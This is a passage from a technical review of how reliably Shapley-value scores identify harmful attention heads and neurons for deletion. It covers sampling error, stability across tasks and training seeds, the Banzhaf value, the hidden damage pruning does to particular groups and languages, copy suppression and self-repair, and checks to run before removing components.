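The estimate $\hat{\varphi}_i$ approximates $\varphi_i$, the value that unlimited orders and examples would give. Sampling more orders and using more examples both reduce the estimate's error. A new task or training run changes $\varphi_i$ itself, so two rankings may differ even if both are exact.

### Repeating the estimate

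Held and Yang found the same negative heads in three separate runs of their method. Ghorbani and Zou compared adaptive sampling with much longer plain sampling on SqueezeNet, and the two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988. *ShapLoRA* (2026) applies a Shapley-style score to low-rank adapters, small sets of weights added to a language model to fine-tune it. Three runs with different random masks gave rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

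Held and Yang's result is the most relevant to deletion because it concerns the components with negative Shapley values themselves. A correlation over thousands of filters can be high even if the few lowest-ranked ones change places.

This agreement does not show that the same components would be harmful on new examples. If every run uses the same 512 examples, any peculiarity of those examples affects every run equally. Suppose a head causes errors only on sentences with double negatives, and the sample contains four times as many of these as usual. The runs would then agree with each other, but all of them would overstate how harmful the head is.

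*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to choose passages for a language model's prompt, shows that if the measured score of every coalition is within $\epsilon$ of its true score, each Shapley value is within $2\epsilon$ of its true value. This follows because a marginal contribution is the difference between two scores. The limit doesn't depend on the number of sampled orders, so more passes make the estimates more precise but don't correct the error from a poor attribution set.

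### What 512 examples can show

One example out of 512 is worth 0.2 points of accuracy. Suppose that removing a head changes whether the model is right on 5% of the examples, about 26 of them, and that gains and losses nearly balance. Each example then contributes +1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$. The standard error of the head's effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{512}} \approx 0.0099$$

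or about 1 point. If 15 answers improved and 11 got worse, accuracy would rise by 0.8 points, which is well within the range of chance.

| Examples | Standard error | Smallest effect that passes a one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 512 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 25,000 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

These figures are for removing a head from one network. A Shapley value averages over many coalitions, and if different examples change in different coalitions, some of the noise cancels. If the per-example values had a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error on 512 examples would be 0.4 points. Researchers can calculate the actual standard error from their own scores.

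The section on sampling described a head with an estimated value of −0.5 points, which Held and Yang's rule would delete only after about 2,600 passes. With a standard error of 1 point from the choice of examples, a head with no effect would get an estimate that low about 31% of the time. The attribution set would need about 5,400 examples for an estimate of −0.5 points to pass a one-sided 5% test.

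### False alarms among 144 heads

At a one-sided error rate of 5%, testing 144 harmless heads would wrongly flag about seven as harmful. Held and Yang deleted fewer than that on XNLI, an average of 5.7 per language, so the number of heads with negative Shapley values is weak evidence that any were harmful. The rise in accuracy on separate test data is better evidence.

The Bernstein bound is conservative, so it probably keeps the number of false alarms from random orders well below seven. A stricter rule would divide the permitted error rate by 144. Both terms of the bound depend on $\ln(3/\delta)/t$, so the stricter rule needs about 2.5 times as many samples, or 6,400 instead of 2,600 in the same example.

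That correction doesn't deal with errors caused by the choice of examples. If every true value were zero, about half the heads would still have a negative value on any particular 512 examples. With unlimited passes, the rule would delete all of these, about 72 heads. In practice, the bound is loose enough that it happens to prevent some of these deletions. After 1,000 passes, a head with the spread assumed earlier would need an estimate below about −1.2 points to be deleted. More passes would tighten the bound, so running the estimation for longer without adding examples could lead to worse deletions.

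Held and Yang also cite the correlation between languages as a sign of stability. But the XNLI examples they compared were translations of the same sentences, so a quirk of the sample could appear in every language.

### Changing the examples

*Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) is the most direct test with Shapley values, and its results are encouraging. It ranked neurons in networks that learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. The Shapley rankings stayed consistent between balanced test data and data with a shifted distribution, while the standard score for these networks gave very different rankings on the two datasets. Transformers and image classifiers may behave differently.

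Other measures of individual components have been less stable. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) used activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another, called the donor. It tested 42 components under four random pairings of inputs and donors. After correction for multiple testing, between 15 and 23 components had a significant effect under each pairing, but only 14 did under all four. Of the 12 components that were significant under only some pairings, ten were single attention heads with very small effects, while whole blocks gave stable results. Heads with slightly negative Shapley values could be just as sensitive to the choice of examples.

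*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) selected 30% of a language model's neurons using Wikipedia text, then repeated the selection with general web text. It measured overlap as the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in either, which would be about 0.18 for random selections:

| Basis for selecting neurons | Overlap between the two texts |
|---|---|
| Weights or typical size of activations | 0.94–0.99 |
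| Attribution methods, which estimate effects on the output | 0.65–0.77 |

The first kind of score is more stable because it barely depends on the text. That doesn't make it a better guide to what the neurons do, since ranking neurons by index number would also be stable, but useless. The attribution methods still selected mostly the same neurons on Wikipedia and web text, but the differences could matter. With integrated gradients, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 98 after deleting the neurons selected using Wikipedia text and 206 after deleting those selected using web text.

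Selections of neurons also seem to be less repeatable than selections of heads. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched two protein language models for the components that detect repeated sequences, using five random seeds for each model:

| | Found with any seed | Found with at least four of five |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-3, attention heads | 180 | 149 |
| ESM-3, neurons | 9,461 | 3,394 |
| ESM-C, attention heads | 124 | 102 |
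| ESM-C, neurons | 19,233 | 3,510 |

The researchers suggest that some neurons matter only for particular examples, and that selecting a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer adds to the variation. Their method did not use Shapley values, but ranking thousands of neurons or filters probably requires more examples than ranking 144 heads.

### From one task to another

In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva computed separate head values for each of 67 grammatical constructions in BERT and RoBERTa, two English models with 144 heads each. The models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. The constructions included subject-verb agreement and the use of words such as "ever" that need a negative context.

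Fekete and Bjerva sorted the constructions into ten groups with similar head values, separately for each model. Six of the ten groups largely matched between the models, and many contained constructions that linguists also treat as related. So the values capture something systematic about each task, but they also differ between tasks, even when every task is a judgement about English grammar.

As a check, Fekete and Bjerva removed the ten heads most valuable for one construction and measured the damage to others. In three of the six matching groups tested in BERT, the damage was significantly greater for constructions in the same group. In the other three, the important heads were either not specific to the group or too numerous for ten deletions to have a clear effect.

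The groups themselves are not very stable, at least in BERT. Fekete and Bjerva repeated the grouping 100 times and measured the match with their original groups on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| | Match with original BERT groups | Match with original RoBERTa groups |
|---|---|---|
| New BERT groups | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| New RoBERTa groups | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Random groups | 0.28 | 0.29 |

BERT's new groups matched its original ones no better than RoBERTa's did. The grouping algorithm starts from random positions, so the groups can differ even if the Shapley values don't change. The values are also noisy because each comes from only 100 sentence pairs. If removing a head changed 5% of the answers, the standard error would be 2.2 percentage points.

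Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, compared head rankings across 14 tasks in OPT-66B, a language model with 4,608 heads. Their gradient score was unsigned, so it shows how much a head matters but not whether it is harmful. The rankings for every pair of tasks had a positive rank correlation, but some correlations were weak. The ranking for ReCoRD, a reading test, had a correlation of only 0.13 with those for COPA and Winogrande, two tests of common sense.

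The most important heads overlapped much more than that figure suggests. The top 30% for ReCoRD included 71% of the top 30% for COPA and 76% of those for Winogrande, compared with 30% expected by chance. A ranking can therefore be good enough to find the heads to keep even if most of its order changes between tests. Removing half the heads by the ReCoRD ranking hardly affected accuracy on the other two tests, but removing 70% caused a sharp drop.

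The rankings changed even with the number of worked examples in the prompt. For the same task, rankings from prompts with zero, one and five examples had an average correlation of only 0.37 to 0.41. Some of this variation may be noise, because when Bansal and colleagues removed 70% of the attention heads, accuracy on ReCoRD was higher with the ranking averaged over all 14 tasks than with ReCoRD's own ranking.

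### Training the network again

No published test appears to compare components' Shapley values across training seeds, the random choices that set a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The closest evidence is in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks with five seeds each, always starting from the same pretrained weights. They then removed the heads with the lowest gradient scores for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance.

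Agreement between seeds on which heads survived was only slight. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.15 and 0.32 on every task. If half the heads survived each time, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that two seeds matched on 62.5% of heads, compared with 50% by chance. Most heads had low scores, so removing any of them had about the same effect on the model, and small differences determined which were removed first.

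A minority of components survived with all five seeds. On most tasks, a network made only of these components kept 10% to 26% of the full model's weights and lost about 10 points of performance. The set of most important components is therefore more repeatable than the order of the rest. It is unknown whether the same is true of the most harmful components, because the gradient score has no sign and so can't distinguish them from helpful ones.

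The instability that Prasanna and colleagues found came from changing the seed of the original fine-tuning. Held and Yang attribute it to repeated fine-tuning during pruning, which their own method avoids, but Prasanna and colleagues chose the surviving heads by switching heads off and fine-tuned the pruned models only afterwards. Held and Yang's three matching runs do not appear to have varied the original fine-tuning seed.

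*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) separates the effect of training randomness from the effect of the test examples, though it studies Shapley values for input features, not network components. It trained 50 models on the same data with different seeds and counted the pairs of features whose order was unstable. There were 102 unstable pairs with a fixed test set and 162 when the test set also varied. A larger test set would not have removed the instability caused by training randomness.

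Training a model from scratch creates a further problem, because its head numbers have no meaning outside that model. An attention layer sums its heads' outputs, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping heads 5 and 9 of a layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has about $10^{104}$ equivalent arrangements, and training doesn't favour any one of them. Layer 6, head 5 in a newly trained model could therefore do something entirely different from the head with that number in another XLM-R.

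In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small GPT-style designs from different starting weights. To compare heads across copies, they matched each head with the one in the same layer of every other copy that had the most similar attention patterns over 100 prompts, then averaged these similarities. In one eight-layer design, the average was close to 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the fifth.

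Even 0.70 may overstate the stability of the middle layers, since choosing the most similar of eight candidates raises the similarity between unrelated heads. Heads with similar attention patterns can also pass on different information, and their Shapley values may differ. Bali and colleagues did not measure Shapley values, but they found that the less stable heads tended to matter more in later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy.

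When Bali and colleagues used an optimiser with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, matching improved considerably in the deeper models and perplexity hardly changed.

Copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually keep its numbering of attention heads, so it is easy to compare the same head across copies. Researchers could fine-tune XLM-R on XNLI with five different seeds and check whether layer 6, head 5 has a negative Shapley value each time. If it does, the harm probably comes from pretraining. Otherwise, anyone who fine-tunes a new copy would have to estimate the values again.

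### Deleting only what survives resampling

Bootstrapping is a simple way to measure the error from the choice of examples. It treats the attribution set as a stand-in for all possible examples and draws new samples from it:

1. For each coalition, record which examples the network gets right, not only its accuracy.
2. Draw 512 examples at random from the original 512, allowing repeats.
3. Recalculate every component's Shapley value on the new sample.
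4. Repeat many times, and delete only components with a negative value in every resample.

The third step doesn't require running the network again, because each resample only changes how many times each example's value counts in the component's average.

The number of resamples $B$ determines how strict the rule is. If a component's true value is zero and the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected share of negative resamples is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that all $B$ are negative is therefore about $1/(B+1)$:

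| Resamples | Expected false deletions if all 144 heads have true values of zero | Chance of deleting a head estimated at 2 standard errors below zero | 3 standard errors below | 4 standard errors below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.9 | 63% | 97% | over 99% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 10% | 87% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | under 1% | 26% | 97% |

Using 20 resamples protects against false alarms no better than an ordinary 5% test. Using 1,000 almost eliminates them, but a head then has an even chance of deletion only if its value is more than three standard errors below zero. With 512 examples and a standard error of 1 point, that means more than 3 points below zero, and few heads would qualify. On XNLI, deleting an average of 5.7 heads raised accuracy by 1.6 points, or about 0.3 points per head if the gains added up.

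Showing that a whole set of deletions helps is much easier than showing that any one head is harmful. Suppose that removing six heads changes 10% of the answers on a separate test set of 5,000 examples. The standard error of the gain is about 0.45 points, so a gain of 1.6 points is clearly more than chance. Researchers can therefore have good evidence that a repair works without knowing which of the deleted heads were harmful. The bootstrap is most useful for claims about individual heads, such as the claim that layer 6, head 5 serves Swahili.

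Bootstrapping cannot correct an attribution set that represents the wrong population. If all 512 examples come from news articles, so does every resample.

### The Banzhaf value

Another remedy is to replace the Shapley value with one that is less sensitive to errors in the scores. The Banzhaf value is also an average of marginal contributions, but it gives every coalition the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

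The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so a coalition counts far more if few others have the same size. In the background's three-component example, C contributes 0, −15, −9 and −3 to the four coalitions it can join. Its Banzhaf value is the plain mean of these, −6.75, while its Shapley value is −5. A and B have Banzhaf values of 25.25 and 18.25. The three Banzhaf values add up to 36.75, not the full score of 42, so the Banzhaf value lacks the efficiency property, but a ranking doesn't need it.

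Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, proved that this equal weighting gives the greatest protection against noise among all semivalues. They considered pairs of players in which one is better than the other by at least $\tau$ on average at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest total change to the scores that could reverse the order of such a pair. "Total" here means the square root of the sum of squared changes over all $2^n$ coalitions. In multiples of $\tau$, their formulas give:

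| Players | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |
| 144 | 1 | 101 | $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ |

The last figure is less extraordinary than it looks, because the total noise also grows with the number of coalitions. If every score is wrong by less than $\tau/2$, all three measures keep the pair in the right order, however many players there are. The Banzhaf value has an advantage when a few scores have larger errors and those errors are in the coalitions that most affect the ranking. For the Shapley value, these are the very small and nearly complete coalitions, which individually carry the most weight, whereas the Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally.

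Wang and Jia tested the values on training images. They scored each coalition of images by the accuracy of a network trained on it, and repeated the calculation with five training seeds. For 20 images, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out.

A more stable ranking was not always better at finding harmful players. When Wang and Jia gave 10% of the training examples wrong labels, Banzhaf values identified them more accurately than Shapley values on eight of 13 datasets. Shapley values did better on four, in some cases by a wide margin, and the two tied on one.

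Banzhaf values may also improve stability much less for components. In Wang and Jia's experiment, the noise came from training a new network for every coalition. Switching off heads in a finished network involves no training, so a coalition always gets the same score on the same examples. The remaining error comes from the choice of examples and affects related coalitions in similar ways. If this error is small enough in every score, Shapley values also rank clearly different components correctly, and the gap between 0.856 and 0.038 is a poor guide to how much Banzhaf values would help.

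Weighting all coalitions equally has another drawback for repair, because most coalitions contain about half the components. With 144 heads, roughly 95% of the weight falls on coalitions of 60 to 83 other heads. Inception-v3 stopped working when Ghorbani and Zou switched off a random tenth of its filters, so almost every coalition in its Banzhaf average would be a broken network. The resulting ranking might be stable, but it would be a poor guide to how much each filter matters in the working network.

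A modified version could avoid this by switching each component on with a probability of 95% instead of 50%. Each component's value would be the average score of the sampled networks with it on, minus the average score of those with it off. Wang and Jia use the same calculation to estimate ordinary Banzhaf values, and it is efficient because every scored network helps estimate every component's value. The modified version would lose the guarantee of the largest safety margin, but it would measure components in networks close to the one people intend to use.

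## What can removal damage that the score did not measure?

Removing a component can worsen a network's performance on any ability, group of people or kind of input that the score left out. A Shapley value describes a component's effect on one score, averaged over one set of examples, but a deleted component is missing for every input the network receives. For example, deleting the attention head that Held and Yang found useful only for Swahili could make the network worse at Swahili. Removing 16 filters from Inception-v3 to block an attack lowered its ordinary accuracy by seven points.

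### One head, two tasks

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, built a small attention model in which this conflict can be calculated exactly. The model learns two tasks, both with an input $U$ that is randomly +1 or −1. In task A, $U$ is unrelated to the answer, so its ideal weight is 0. In task B, the answer includes $2U$, so its ideal weight is 2. The model has to use the same weight $w$ in both tasks, so its squared errors are $w^2$ in task A and $(w-2)^2$ in task B. Training settles on $w = 1$, which minimizes their sum.

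Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights puts each input almost entirely in one of the model's three heads. The chance that $U$ has a head to itself is 4/9. That head then contributes the same amount whichever other heads are on, so its Shapley values follow directly from the errors:

| | Error, complete model | Error, head removed | Head's Shapley value (score: minus the error) |
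|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Task B | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | +1 |

Someone who scored only task A would correctly find the head harmful there, but deleting it would quadruple the error on task B. The complete model has the lowest possible average error, so the harm on task A does not mean that training went wrong.

In real language models, Nguyen and colleagues searched for sets of up to three attention heads whose removal would improve performance on a task. They found such a set for each of the 12 combinations of three models and four tests. SmolLM3's arithmetic score rose the most, from 70.4% to 83.5%. They tested each removal only on the task they had used to choose it, so we don't know whether it damaged other abilities.

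### What average accuracy hides

The best-known evidence of hidden damage comes from pruning single weights. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers at each pruning level, removing the smallest weights during training. They then tested whether each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, had gained or lost accuracy relative to the overall average:

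| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes with a significant shift | Images with a new most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

Testing 1,000 classes at the 5% significance level would flag about 50 by chance, so the result at 30% means little. At 50%, overall accuracy had fallen by less than a percentage point, but more than three times as many classes had shifted as expected by chance. More classes gained accuracy than lost it, but the losses were larger.

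Many of the images whose predicted label changed after pruning were already hard to classify. The unpruned networks classified only about 40% of a sample of them correctly, and human reviewers judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20%, compared with 9% of other images. Some of the apparent damage therefore concerns images with no clear right answer. *As easy as PIE* (2025) repeated the test on language models and also found much larger losses on the affected examples than on average. Part of that gap comes from the test itself, which selects examples on which the pruned and unpruned models disagree.

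For damage to groups of people, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Removing 95% of its weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. Their relative changes imply these error rates:

| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other hair classified as blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
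| Blond hair missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first row, in which errors rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. They attribute the difference to the training data, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the images. But in the second row, errors rose by 8% for men and 40% for women. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both. The damage was uneven, but which group it affected more depends on the type of error.

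Removing weights can change predictions for individual images even when average accuracy rises. With half the weights removed, average accuracy rose slightly to 94.8%, but the most common predicted label changed for 638 of roughly 20,000 test images.

### Speech and language models

An experiment on speech recognition comes closer to deleting components, because it removed whole layers. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, took layers from the top of the 32-layer network that processes the sound. After each cut, they retrained the small part that connects it to a language model. The table gives word error rates, where lower is better, for all speakers and for three of the seven ethnic groups:

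| | Complete | 2 layers removed | 8 layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All speakers | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% |
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% |
| Native American | 21.5% | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% |

The two-layer cut looks like an improvement in the first row alone. The rise for Black speakers had a p-value of 0.009, slightly above the usual threshold after correction for seven groups, but the gap between Black and Asian speakers widened with every further cut. Gaps between accents in a second collection of recordings did not clearly widen, so the effect depends on the data.

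Pruning a multilingual model can likewise improve performance in some languages and reduce it in others. Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*, pruned multilingual BERT while fine-tuning it to find names in 40 languages. With 50% to 70% of the weights removed, performance improved slightly in 26 languages, including the three that had only 100 training sentences each. Beyond 70%, performance fell most in the languages with the least training data. So even when moderate pruning helps a language with little training data, heavier pruning may still harm it.

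*The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B, and accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. *UniComp* (2026) also found greater losses outside English, but no consistent extra loss for languages with little data. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) removed experts from mixture-of-experts models and found mostly equal damage across languages. Only nine of 40 comparisons showed a significantly larger loss outside English. Eight of those came from one task, which favored English because one possible mistake was leaving the opening words untranslated.

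Opposite changes in two groups can also cancel out in an overall score. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three language models with 11 compression methods. In one model, removing 15% of the layers increased stereotyped answers by about 7 points in examples about men and reduced them by about 9 in examples about women, so the overall score barely changed. The loss was not always greatest for rare information. On one set of factual questions, the models lost a larger share of their knowledge about well-known subjects than about obscure ones.

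Deletions meant to reduce bias can also increase it. Martra (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, switched off neurons that responded to demographic details. Some had pushed the model towards a stereotype and others away from it, so the net effect could be to increase or reduce bias.

### A head that pushes against the right answer

A component can lower the score on a task by doing something that is useful elsewhere. The clearest case is head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied in detail. It works in three steps:

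1. Earlier parts of the model predict that a word already in the text will come next.
2. The head attends to the earlier appearance of that word.
3. The head's output makes the word less likely.

For example, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing explain that GPT-2 Small completes "All's fair in love and" with "war", but removing the head changes the completion to "love". To find out how much of the head's effect steps 2 and 3 explain, they removed everything else the head does. On ordinary web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

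In a test where the model must complete "John and Mary went to the store, and Mary gave a drink to", three earlier heads copy "John", the right answer, and the suppressing head then makes "John" less likely. If the score is the model's preference for "John" over "Mary", the suppressing head lowers it. When the copying heads are off, the suppressing head has little to suppress, so its Shapley value would probably be negative too. Earlier researchers had found such heads in narrow tests and knew only that the heads favoured wrong answers.

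The benefit appears in calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a repeated word is the correct continuation 60% of the time, but the copying heads give it a probability of 90%. The suppressing head lowers that to 60%, and the rest of the probability goes to the right alternative. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word:

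| | Share of cases | Loss without the head | Loss with the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word is correct | 60% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Another word is correct | 40% | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| **Average** | | **0.98** | **0.67** |

On a test containing only the first kind of case, the head would score as harmful, although the head reduces the average loss by almost a third. Accuracy would not show this benefit, because the repeated word is the model's first choice with or without the head.

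McDougall and colleagues found that most heads directly increase overconfidence, while one copy-suppressing head reduces it. They leave open whether the head develops because it improves calibration or only because it stops careless copying. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a copy-suppressing head that slightly raised confidence in a tiny model, so better calibration may not explain why every such head develops.

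*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traced suppression through the training of Pythia, a family of language models. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name in the same kind of two-name test, which is the wrong answer. At its worst, the smallest of the three main models chose correctly only 31.7% of the time. A head that suppresses the repeated name developed later, and copying its final weights into the early models produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that full training brought. Suppression therefore helps Pythia on a task where it hurts GPT-2 Small, because Pythia's head suppresses the wrong name instead of the right one.

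Attention heads that help a model resist a false statement in its prompt do not seem to distinguish true statements from false ones. Campregher et al. concluded in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* that these heads suppress copying in general, since strengthening them can also suppress correct facts.

Opposing contributions are common in language models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers partly reverse the previous layer's output in five of seven model families. This pattern is absent at the start of training and grows stronger as training continues, which suggests it is useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes single neurons that play a similar role by making a model less certain. So a negative Shapley value on a narrow test is weak evidence that a component is defective.

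### When other components compensate

After a removal, later components may change their output and make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. If removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Across several model families, they found that this compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between inputs. For some inputs it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct word's score.

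Copy suppression accounts for some of this compensation, because a suppressing head has less to suppress once the copying heads are gone. In the test with John and Mary, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to such heads. Other heads are backups that do little until the main ones are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backups in GPT-2 Small. These heads ranked near the bottom when the researchers removed heads one at a time from the complete model, but near the top once the three main heads were gone.

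A deleted behaviour can partly return, or survive only on inputs the researchers did not test. Shapley values have an advantage over leave-one-out because they also include each component's effect when the main attention heads are off. But they are still computed only on the inputs in the attribution set.

### Checks before accepting a removal

The first check is to test the model on fresh examples after removal. For SmolLM3, Nguyen and colleagues tried 576 single heads and 165 combinations before choosing a set to remove. Choosing the best of 741 candidates adds to the risk of overfitting, so they measured the gains on separate data. Even then, the 1.6-point gain in programming was only eight problems out of 500, which could be chance. The fresh examples should also include other kinds of input, because new sentences about John and Mary would test only the same narrow task.

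Researchers should report results separately for each group and language, because the loss for Black speakers in the speech experiment did not show up in the average. If the examples have no group labels, researchers can inspect the ones where the network's answer changed. Hooker and colleagues needed 30 networks per pruning level to separate the effect of pruning from random differences in training. When a component is deleted without retraining, comparing the network's answers once before and after the deletion is enough to show which ones changed.

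Abilities that nobody meant to change also need testing, as task B illustrates. The test format affects how much damage is visible. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, pruning lowered average accuracy only from 90.0% to 86.8% when the model chose among four answers, but from 46.9% to 37.8% on a subset of the questions when it had to write the answer itself. The knowledge was often still there, since the correct answer appeared among ten sampled attempts almost as often as before pruning. Pruning can also weaken safety training, so a model's refusals of harmful requests need retesting.

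Calibration should be measured separately because removing a suppressing head can make a model overconfident without changing its accuracy. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) found that calibration worsened in Mistral and Llama as the researchers removed more attention layers. Wu and colleagues found that mildly compressed models typically gave their new wrong answers a confidence of 40% to 60%. They also warn that calibration can seem to improve when a model collapses, because its confidence and accuracy both fall to nearly zero. Calibration should therefore be reported together with accuracy.

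Finally, researchers should compare the removal with several random removals of the same number of components, preferably from the same layers. A model can do better without a useful head because other components compensate, so a gain alone doesn't show that the chosen components were harmful. The comparison should cover side effects as well as the target score. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off a few heads with extreme Shapley-based scores improved accuracy, but switching off more made accuracy collapse. In a model with 7 billion weights, this happened at about 200 heads on one task and 400 on another, whereas random removal caused a gradual decline.
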